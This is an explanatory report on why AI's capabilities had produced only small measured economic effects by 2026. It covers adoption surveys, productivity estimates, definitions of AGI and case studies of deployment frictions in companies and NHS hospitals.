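# Economic blockers to realising AI's potential: deployment frictions, capital cycles and estimates of how long until AGI

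## What separates what AI can do from what it does for the economy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought. Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, large language models have received most of the investment and accounted for most of the progress. They learn to write, reason and program from huge amounts of text, and then from practice on problems with checkable answers. By late 2026 the best models were extremely capable, but their effect on the economy was still small. Economists, forecasters and AI developers disagree about what causes this gap and how long it will last.

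*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems in October 2026, many of them decades old. It also reports that by September the best models could finish software tasks that take a human expert more than sixteen hours, at least half the time. Yet most US firms use AI lightly or not at all, and its effect on national productivity growth has been small so far, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026).

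### Capability, adoption and effect

A model's capability is what it can do when tested. Adoption is who uses the model, how much, and for what. An effect is a change in something that a business or a country measures, such as output, costs or profit. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a level of capability, not yet reached, at which AI can do nearly all non-physical work at least as well as skilled people. Commentators often confuse capability, adoption and effects. They predict mass unemployment because a model has produced a new proof, or decide that the models don't work because a survey finds flat profits, but neither conclusion follows from the evidence.

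The length of task an AI model can complete depends on how reliably it has to succeed. The sixteen-hour figure comes from the research group METR, which times human experts on tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. At an 80% success rate, 80,000 Hours reports, the length drops to about three hours. The looser standard is good enough for proving theorems, because a computer can pick out one correct proof from a hundred attempts, but a payroll department can't work that way. Errors also compound over a long job. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete twenty steps without an error only about 12% of the time, compared with 82% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make a useless product useful rather suddenly.

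Several steps lie between a capable model and a changed economy. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), separates invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell gives an example from legal practice. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms in general take up the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the economic transformation to take decades.

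Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, has depth as well as breadth. People who believe in rapid diffusion cite the fact that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the opposing camp's reply, that the right measure is deep integration into the economy rather than sign-ups. That seems correct, since an office where everybody has a login and asks for the occasional email has changed far less than one that has rebuilt its work around the model. But depth can grow quickly too. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) use OpenAI's records of its corporate customers to attribute about half of the growth in those customers' use between June 2025 and March 2026 to firms that were already customers at the start of that period.

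Even deep adoption of AI doesn't determine its economic effect. The investor Nathan Benaich argues in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that whether a company uses AI, whether it pays for AI and whether it earns a return need to be measured separately. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives reported no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

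### How a capable model can change nothing

A motor insurer might test a model that reads accident reports, photographs and policy terms and recommends a payment. If the model does as well as experienced staff on a thousand old claims, it is capable of the work, but the insurer's accounts haven't changed. The policy records may be in a thirty-year-old system that the model can't access. The company's lawyers may also want a named employee to sign every refusal, and if that employee rereads the whole file because they are answerable for the decision, the model saves no time.

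Price matters as well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the condition in a compact form. Spread all the tasks in the economy along a line from 0 to 1. Let c(i) be the cost of having an AI agent do task i, including the cost of measuring the task well enough to automate it, and let w be the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. Then

share of tasks open to automation = ∫₀¹ I(c(i) < w) di,

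where I equals 1 if the agent is cheaper than the person and 0 if it isn't. A companion formula counts the tasks whose results a human expert can check for less than the most that anyone would pay for checking. If the insurer's agent handles a claim for $2, against $20 of an employee's time, the task meets the first condition comfortably. If checking the recommendation takes as long as deciding the claim from scratch, it may well fail the second.

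Suppose the insurer gets past all of this, and the model makes reading and writing, which fill half of a claims handler's day, ten times as fast. The old day's work then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a day, so the handler can get through about 1.8 times as many claims. 80,000 Hours does the same calculation for software engineers and finds that if coding is half the job, coding ten times as fast only about doubles what an engineer produces. The insurer's output doesn't rise at all, because the number of claims depends on how many drivers crash. The company can still cut its wage bill, settle claims sooner or look harder for fraud, but its managers have to reorganise the department to do any of these.

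Economists use the term "complementary investment" for what the insurer must spend on new procedures, training, usable data and reorganisation before the technology pays off. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) traces the idea to research from around 2000, which found that computers improved firms' performance through organisational changes, not through hardware alone. Similarly, Chatterji and colleagues found that US public companies that had built up more overhead spending per employee by 2021, a rough measure of organisational capability, were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise later. This correlation weakens and is no longer statistically significant when they exclude technology and research-heavy firms.

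Large complementary investment is typical of general-purpose technologies such as steam, electricity and the computer. These technologies have uses across most of the economy, keep improving, and lead to further inventions. Carollo and colleagues think that AI shows all of these traits and will probably have large, lasting effects on productivity, though they say they are unsure of the size and timing. *AI and the Economy* (2026) also classes AI as a general-purpose technology, and adds that the biggest gains from such technologies often come from the later inventions they make possible. That is a good reason to be patient with weak statistics, but the argument needs care because a modest technology would also produce weak statistics.

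### Blockers on using AI and blockers on improving it

A blocker is anything outside the model's own ability that delays or limits its economic effect. Deployment frictions are the blockers an organisation meets when it tries to put an existing system to work. The insurer's were data the model couldn't reach, old software and legal liability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists organisational frictions, the work of integration, and cost as reasons why AI may spread slowly even if its capabilities advance fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities does. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years and a better model does not by itself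 shorten them.

Other blockers make it harder to build better models. Developers need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which requires chips, electricity and a lot of money. This money is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on assets that last for years, here mainly chips, data centres and power equipment. Capex tends to move in cycles. Companies build through a boom until they have built too much or their backers lose confidence, then spending slumps and may take years to recover. A slump would slow research as well as construction, because researchers need compute for experiments as well as for the final training of a model. Physical shortages could also slow both, even if backers stayed confident. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the supply of chip-making machines held back the growth of compute, progress that used to take two years would take three to five.

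Only blockers on making better AI, such as a shortage of chips, power or money, delay AGI directly. If every insurer in the world banned language models tomorrow, a laboratory with enough of all three could still train a stronger model next year.

Some blockers slow both the development of AI and its use. Compute is the clearest case, because the same data centres train new models and answer customers' requests. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that the current shortage was of memory chips and that his company had to balance serving users against training. Law also affects both, since a rule about who may sign a medical report slows the use of AI and a refused permit for a power station slows its training.

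Deployment frictions can also delay AGI indirectly, by reducing revenue. Insurers and hospitals that can't make the models work will not pay much for them, and investors who see no revenue may decline to fund the next, more expensive round of training. 80,000 Hours describes a race in which models must improve enough to generate the money for training their successors before that training becomes unaffordable, and it expects the outcome around 2028–2032. The distinction between what AI can do and what it does for the economy would blur further if AI cannot learn many jobs without years of real data that only wide deployment would supply, because slow diffusion would then itself hold back capability. 80,000 Hours lists this as one way progress could disappoint, and judges that most such obstacles would eventually be overcome, though they could push AGI into the late 2030s.

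There is some evidence that optimists and sceptics disagree more about how capable AI will become than about the blockers to its economic effects. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the AI company Anthropic, found that 91% of Anthropic's staff but only 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among both staff and US workers, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong in both groups. The two groups therefore seem to differ over how capable AI will become, but to have similar ideas of how capability leads to job losses. However, unemployment is only one economic effect, and the survey can't establish which group's expectations are right.

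### Why the definition of AGI matters

How much the economic blockers affect the date of AGI depends on how AGI is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes testing whether AI matches the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person, excluding physical skills. A model could pass this test in a laboratory without having any customers, and the paper says explicitly that it does not directly predict automation or diffusion.

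Other definitions include cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that is on sale, outperforms very good professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. An employer who looked only at cost would not replace a worker with a system that cost five times as much, so AGI could exist by this definition and automate rather little.

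A test of actual automation is stricter still, because it measures the share of work that machines do. Every deployment friction delays the date when that test is met, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of diffusion, that date could fall decades after AI is able to do the work.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) uses several definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It was not supported under definitions based on a profile of mental abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it couldn't be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and the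 models have improved a great deal since, so the individual results may not hold, but the disagreement among definitions doesn't depend on them.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when the same would hold for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 69-year gap shouldn't be read as the time that diffusion takes, because both groups were told to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two answers should have been close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they weren't, but their suggestions include that respondents read adoption into the question about occupations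 despite its wording, or had physical work in mind when answering it.

At least one of the same survey's forecasts has aged badly. It gave even odds that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI resolved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids, in 2026.

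## How widely is AI used, and has it raised output yet?

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US businesses use AI in the newest reading of the Census Bureau's business survey, and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months. The share has risen quickly from between 17% and 20%, where it stayed from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It is now 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months ago. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms have adopted AI, while growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees.

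A business counts as a user if it uses AI in any of its functions, so a plumber who drafts invoices with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its fraud department around AI. Surveys of workers give a better idea of how heavily AI is used. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on web surveys of a random sample of working adults. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but in most industries it was 8% to 17%.

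Official European statistics leave out businesses with fewer than ten employees. Among the businesses they cover, Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 20% in the EU used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023. Some national offices have since published figures for 2026. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports 37% adoption in Germany, up from 26% a year earlier. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points to 55%, and Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) reports a rise of 6.3 points to 18.5% in Latvia. Adoption in all three countries grew by roughly two-fifths to a half in a year.

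The shares of firms using AI in Germany (37%) and the United States (25%) are not directly comparable, because the German figure excludes firms with fewer than five employees, which make up more than half of US firms. When Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia the same questions, the US had the highest share of firms using AI, at 78%, and Australia the lowest, at 59%, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

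### Why the surveys disagree

Several groups measured AI use in the United States at nearly the same time, in the winter of 2025–26, so comparing their results shows how much the estimates depend on the method. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, adds results from extra questions the Bureau asked businesses in the same months.

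| Unit counted | Who answered | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses, each counting once | Businesses of all sizes | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Businesses, weighted by employees | Businesses of all sizes | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Businesses whose workers use AI for tasks | Businesses of all sizes | 23% (41% weighted by employees) | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
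| Workers using generative AI in their job | Individuals | 41% | Allen |
| Businesses, weighted by employees | Senior executives | 78% (54% for language models) | Allen |

Firm size explains part of the spread in adoption estimates. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but have only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employees have 56%. Large firms adopt AI more, so methods that give them more weight produce higher estimates. Allen thinks the estimates disagree probably mainly because surveys differ in what they count and whom they sample.

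The Census Bureau's weighted figure suggests that firm size matters less than that. Weighting by employees raises the Bureau's result from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap with the executives' 78%. Differences in wording probably explain some of the rest. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in any business function, and the share of manufacturers reporting AI use more than doubled between the old series and the new one. The results also depend on who answers. About one in ten of the Bureau's respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI. Executives should know, but they may also feel pressure to say yes.

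Workers and employers can also give different answers about AI use at the same workplace. The Bureau found that workers used AI for tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used AI in a business function, because some employees start using AI before their employer formally adopts it. Some companies also install AI systems that their staff never use.

These percentages are a poor measure of how heavily AI is used. Among firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives who use AI do so for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubles a person's speed for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, they produce what used to take 41.5 hours, a gain of just under 4%. If AI makes those 1.5 hours only 25% more productive, the gain is below 1%, and few managers would notice it.

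### What firms report about profit and productivity

The consultancy McKinsey's latest annual AI survey covered 1,719 professionals and business leaders. Of these, 37% said AI was having a meaningful effect on operating profit, the same share as a year before (Fortune, 2026). Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive.

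This survey does cover AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that the share of respondents from large organisations who report scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, though it stayed at 22% in smaller ones. That makes the flat 37% more disappointing than it would have been in 2024. But the 37% is a share of respondents, so it would stay flat even if the companies already seeing an effect were earning twice as much from AI.

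The survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity, is larger but goes further back. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the researchers collected the answers between November 2025 and January 2026 and asked about the previous three years, a period that begins around ChatGPT's launch. The most common use was generating text with a language model, at 41% of firms. The result is therefore mostly evidence about chatbots and older kinds of AI, from years when few firms had agents to deploy.

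Yotzov and colleagues report that the same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with average forecasts of 1.4% higher productivity, 0.8% higher output and 0.7% lower employment. The output and employment forecasts together imply a rise of about 1.5% in output per worker, which is consistent with the productivity forecast. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

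A later French survey found a larger share of firms reporting productivity gains. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) covers about 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees that the Banque de France surveyed between late February and early April 2026. Of these firms, 67% used generative AI, mostly in a limited or experimental way, and 31% of those users had already noticed a productivity gain. That is about a fifth of all the firms, compared with roughly a tenth in the four-country survey. Better tools could explain the difference, but the surveys covered different countries and firm sizes and asked different questions, so the comparison isn't good evidence of a trend.

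Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and also found adoption widespread but shallow. Most firms mainly bought subscriptions, which they can do without changing anything else, and the typical firm had added little capital. Where labour productivity had improved, the gains came mainly from innovation and demand, such as new products, rather than from cutting costs. They describe a productivity paradox like those seen with earlier general-purpose technologies, and think the likely explanation is a delay before revenue arrives.

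*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds a robust positive correlation between a firm's commercial performance and the number of functions and tasks in which it uses AI. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), written for the business association Eurochambres, finds a positive link between adoption and labour productivity in Europe from 2021 to 2025. Its fixed-effects regression controls for lasting differences, such as one country having always been more productive than another, but can't rule out that businesses adopt AI in the years when they are doing well and have money to spend. The strongest links were with image recognition and process automation, so this study too provides little evidence about language-model agents.

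### Workers' output and jobs

Studies of individual workers have found much larger gains than firms report. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that most analysts find significant productivity gains for workers or firms, and cite two papers from 2023. In one, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. That half took about 40% less time and wrote better. In the other, Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors followed about 5,000 customer-support staff as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Those who had it resolved about 14% more problems an hour, and novices gained the most.

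Both studies measured output directly and had a comparison group, which the executive surveys lack. But they tested early language models that drafted text for a person to use and were far weaker than current agents. The writing experiment also measured isolated tasks rather than whole jobs.

Recent figures on workers' productivity are mostly self-reported. In Gallup's May 2026 data, 65% of employees in organisations that had introduced AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. These answers are compatible, because someone can save twenty minutes on a report and spend them on email without raising the employer's output.

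AI's effects on employment are visible in a few occupations but hard to find elsewhere. In the Census Bureau's survey, only 2% of firms said AI had reduced their employment, and 66% of users said they used it only to augment tasks. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg points out that this count misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway. Monthly numbers are erratic, with the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recording 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October.

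Goldman's economists also used a model to estimate the net effect, which as of June was a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. Across industries, they find that higher adoption goes with weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment. The losses are concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Goldman's August research described the effects as clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

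Young workers seem to be the worst affected. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below the level otherwise expected (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). This study and Goldman's sort jobs by their exposure to AI in general rather than by the tool in use, so neither can separate the effect of agents from that of chatbots.

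Building AI, as opposed to using it, has already raised output. Goldman estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres have grown by 319,000 more since 2022 than the general construction trend would imply. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US output over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). A new data centre adds to national output as it is built, even if it is never used profitably, so this growth is not evidence that AI makes other businesses more productive.

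### Acemoglu's estimate and its critics

The best-known low forecast dates from 2024, when the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The reasoning is simple: if tasks that make up 1% of the economy's costs become 15% cheaper, the whole economy saves about 0.15%. Acemoglu therefore needed to know what share of tasks AI would take on and how much it would save on each. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, sets out the inputs:

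1. Language models could affect about 20% of US tasks, measured by the wages paid for them.
2. Automation would be profitable for about 23% of those tasks. This number came from a study of computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On these tasks, AI would cut labour costs by about 30%. Labour is about half of the total cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%.
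4. The gain for the economy is then 0.046 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%.

Erdil gets 0.8% by using, in the last step, the rise in productivity that corresponds to a 15% cut in cost (1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%) instead of the cut itself. This choice hardly matters. Errors in the inputs matter more because the method multiplies them together, so an error in any one changes the result by the same proportion. If AI could affect half of all tasks, automation were profitable for half of those, and the total saving were 30%, the same method would give 7.5%.

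Erdil accepts the estimate as reasonable for a technology that amounts to "LLMs, but better", but objects that the first input assumes AI can do only what it could in 2023, while the forecast covers ten years. Erdil's evidence is a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which included none of the abilities that seemed important by 2025, such as answering questions, programming and mathematics. A forecast based on the tasks in that table would have missed nearly everything that businesses now buy. Progress since the essay appeared has made this objection much stronger. The second input is also likely to go out of date, because more tasks become worth automating as models get cheaper and more reliable.

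But Erdil could be right about AI's capabilities and still be wrong about its effect on the economy. He would start from the human brain, which proves that a system with a certain amount of computing power can do any given mental task, and ask when AI developers will find equally good methods. This approach forecasts what AI will be able to do, but not what share of the newly possible tasks firms will automate by a given year. The 23% in Acemoglu's second step was a rough attempt to account for that share.

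Other estimates are mostly higher. Cette and colleagues cite estimates of AI's addition to annual productivity growth ranging from 0.1% (Acemoglu) through 1.5% (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, 2024) to 2.5% (McKinsey, 2023). Compounded over ten years, the two higher figures come to about 16% and 28%. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect a 1.4% gain within three years, twice Acemoglu's figure in less than a third of the time. However, they were guessing about their own firms and probably had output per worker in mind.

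Wachter and Wachter estimate AI's effect on growth from investment rather than from a list of tasks. Five US companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) raised their capital expenditure from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. In the model, the capital a company wants rises in proportion to how productive that capital is. If these companies expect at least to break even on their latest investments, their spending implies that productivity in the AI sector has jumped by a factor of about 2.7. That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. The model also includes a 50% chance of a further jump of the same size in each of two years, which could take the total as high as 58 points.

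The method bases its growth forecast on the beliefs of a few companies' boards, so the forecast is too high if those boards have overestimated demand. The model also assumes that wages and financing adjust without friction. The forecast is best read as an estimate of how much growth would be needed to justify the spending.

### What a small measured effect can mean

If surveys show wide adoption but little effect, it could be that AI is very useful but most firms have barely started using it, that AI is not much use to businesses, or that it is already helping in ways that accounts and national statistics miss.

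Slow diffusion is the explanation with the most direct support. Most adopters use AI in only a few functions, and executives use it for a small part of the week. If slow diffusion is the cause, firms that use AI deeply should already be outperforming others. The Census Bureau's finding that breadth of use correlates with performance is consistent with this, but that correlation would also appear if well-run firms adopt more of everything.

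Controlled studies have found gains in writing and customer support, so it is hard to argue that the technology is weak at those tasks. That argument is more plausible for whole jobs, where an unreliable step can waste more time than the other steps save. It also applies more to past models than to current ones, since a survey about 2023–2025 mostly covers models that their makers have since replaced several times.

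Mismeasurement is the hardest explanation to check. A lawyer who uses AI to write a better contract for the same fee has produced more, but the firm's revenue does not reflect the improvement. Accounts also leave out the value of most complementary investment, so a firm can look less productive while it is investing to become more productive. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. The mismeasurement argument is sound up to a point, but people could use it to explain almost any disappointing result, so testing it requires a date by which the missing gains should appear.

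A large company could test whether current agents raise output by giving them to a random half of its departments and comparing what the two halves produce. None of the business surveys used this design, and the two 2023 studies with comparison groups tested tools that are now obsolete.

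## What stops a capable model from being useful inside an organisation?

A US logistics company with a fleet of refrigerated trailers gets more than 100,000 repair invoices a year from garages all over the country, by email, fax and telephone. Seven full-time employees used to match each one to a template, check it, type it into the accounts system and bill the client. Language models read invoices well, so the company commissioned a system to do this work. An executive at the contractor called the technology the easiest part. The system went into production after eight weeks, and the job now takes two people.

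In *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) describe this project and 50 others at 41 organisations in seven countries. They asked managers what had been hardest to fix, and 77% of the answers concerned data quality, redesigning processes or getting people to change how they work. They relied mainly on managers' accounts and chose only successful projects, so the cases show what success took but not how common it is. Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that measures the benefits of AI.

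Technology executives at big companies give similar answers. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Readiness Gap* (2026) reports that 71% of them think their own organisation limits AI's performance more than the technology does, while 11% blame the technology. But the survey had only 65 respondents, so the lead of the top barrier, integration with existing systems (19%), over data quality (14%) is about three people. PYMNTS, a trade publisher, names no sponsor, but readers who register for the full version agree that it may share their details with one, "if applicable". The respondents also run their companies' AI strategies, so they have some reason to think they chose good tools.

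### Finding the data and making sense of it

The logistics company had about 750 invoice templates. Nobody had reviewed them, and most repeated one another, so staff had to reduce the number before the model could match invoices to them.

Companies had this kind of trouble before language models. *Findings from interviews with firms adopting artificial intelligence* reports what 15 senior AI staff in manufacturing and information technology told the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in interviews meant to help interpret a survey from 2022–23. They described spreadsheets full of unexplained terms, missing or contradictory entries, and data that needed cleaning even when the firm had paid for it. One said that getting permission to use public data could take six months or longer, by which time the data may be out of date. All of them struggled to find people with AI skills. Fifteen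 interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and most of the systems they discussed probably predate ChatGPT.

Untidy data seems to matter less now. Only 6% of the deployments that Pereira and colleagues studied started with fully ready data, and 59% of those whose data arrangements they could assess had data scattered across different teams' systems. Companies that connected these sources did as well as those that had put everything in one place. The models often cleaned the data themselves. One manager said that business partners had expected a two-month clean-up, but that the AI found all the problems within a day. Pereira and colleagues warn that their sample probably leaves out projects that failed because of bad data.

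A model can't use knowledge that nobody has written down. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, looked for signs of this problem in a million records of businesses' requests to Claude, Anthropic's language model, from August 2025. The requests came through the API, which lets a company's own software call the model. In 77% of the records, the business handed over a task more or less whole, compared with about half of conversations in the ordinary Claude app. About 44% of the requests were for computing and mathematical work, mostly programming. Programming suits a model partly because the code it needs is usually all in one place, whereas much of what matters for a sales plan is unwritten knowledge held by the people who know the customer.

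Appel and colleagues compared how much text businesses sent with how much they got back. Across types of task, a 1% longer input went with a 0.38% longer output, so doubling the input went with an output only about 30% longer (2^0.38 ≈ 1.30). Businesses pay for both input and output, so they have no reason to send more than the model needs. Appel and colleagues therefore infer that complex work requires a disproportionate amount of background information, and that access to information may limit businesses more than the model's ability does. The inference is plausible, though it is convenient for a company that sells models, and the evidence is rather indirect. Output length is a crude measure of complexity, and some models get worse as their inputs get longer, which could produce a similar pattern.

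The logistics company captured its experts' unwritten knowledge by having them review thousands of the system's outputs, on top of their normal work, and explain every mistake. Hiring AI specialists doesn't necessarily avoid this work. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) used 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023 to follow AI workers between firms. Companies became more productive when they hired these workers from firms with few layers of management and a habit of experimenting, but gained little when they hired from other firms. Wang and colleagues think workers at the experimental firms had learned how to fit a model to a particular business.

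### Permission, security and old software

The sensitivity of medical scans can slow the installation of AI tools that read them. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how five hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tried to install a tool that searches existing CT scans for spinal fractures, about half of which go unmentioned in routine reports. The project had a grant, and a hospital that had used the tool since 2018 shared its paperwork. Even so, approval from the hospitals' data-protection staff took 5 to 13 months, and connecting the software and analysing a first scan took another 7 to 13 months. The four hospitals that finished needed 17 to 20 months in all. The fifth withdrew, although its lead clinician was the only one of the five who had installed AI before.

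The law required some of the paperwork, but that doesn't explain why one hospital wanted a single form and another wanted nine. At each hospital, one person handled approvals, often with nobody to cover holidays or illness. Two IT departments took four and six months to answer the first request. The project had budgeted £6,110 for a server and its set-up, but the outside contractors who ran radiology at two of the hospitals charged £15,000 and £20,000.

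The next problem was connecting the tool to the hospitals' image archives. At one hospital, a rule meant to forward each scan to the tool sent more than a hundred copies of it. Engineers searched for the cause for twelve weeks without finding it, so the supplier wrote a patch that accepted only one scan per patient per day. At another hospital, staff at first had to transfer the scans by hand once a week. A model that was better at spotting fractures would not have prevented any of these problems. Two of the paper's authors work for the supplier, so they may have noticed the hospitals' delays more readily than the supplier's.

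A larger NHS programme also ran late. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) describes a £21 million scheme to put AI for chest scans into 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. The tools were due to start work in December 2023, but by June 2025 only 43 trusts were using them. Some of the staff choosing suppliers felt they didn't know enough about AI, and suppliers who lost out disputed the decisions. Hospital staff were also too busy, especially in winter, to help install the tools, which were meant to ease their workload.

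Security review can take longer still. A large US retail bank had a policy against any software outside its own network, which ruled out models that run in a supplier's data centre. Its engineers built a system that replaces the names, account numbers and sums of money in a customer's request with fake ones. The outside model works out what the customer wants, and the bank's own computers then restore the real details. The security work took years, though later projects can reuse it. Pereira and colleagues, who describe the case, say that security stopped none of the projects for which they had full information, but they studied successful projects, so they were unlikely to find any that security had stopped.

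Staff don't always wait for approval to use AI. A semiconductor manufacturer in the same study discovered that its employees were using 1,500 or 1,600 different AI tools before it had an official one.

### Why speeding up part of a process does so little

Suppose the software is installed and works. If AI does a share p of a process s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

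If AI makes 30% of a process ten times faster, the whole process runs 1/(0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37 times faster. A model that did its part instantly would only raise this to 1/0.7 = 1.43. Giving the AI more of the process helps much more. At the original tenfold speed, a 60% share makes the whole process 1/(0.4 + 0.06) = 2.17 times faster. This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

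A large gain on one task can therefore overstate the gain for the whole organisation. OpenAI says an assistant at a global bank's operation in Peru cut the average time to handle a query from about 7.5 minutes to one. If queries took up 30% of an employee's day, the employee would get through about 1.35 times as much work overall. OpenAI is describing its own customer, but even if its figures are accurate, they don't imply anything close to a sevenfold gain for the bank.

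The logistics company did much better. Its team went from seven employees to two, so each person now handles 3.5 times as many invoices. By the formula, AI must have taken over at least 71% of the team's work. This was possible because the system processes each invoice from its arrival to its entry in the accounts. Giving each of the seven employees a chatbot would have left most of those steps to them.

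Most companies seem closer to the chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues studied employees' use of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, six months after their employers adopted it. Their sample has 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, and they used software to sort the messages from 973 of those organisations by task. More than half of active users had used it for documentation or technical writing in the week studied, and nearly half for technical digital work. Many others had drafted messages, looked up facts or done research. Technical staff made up only about 11% of active users at the average firm. Early-career workers were the heaviest users, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm.

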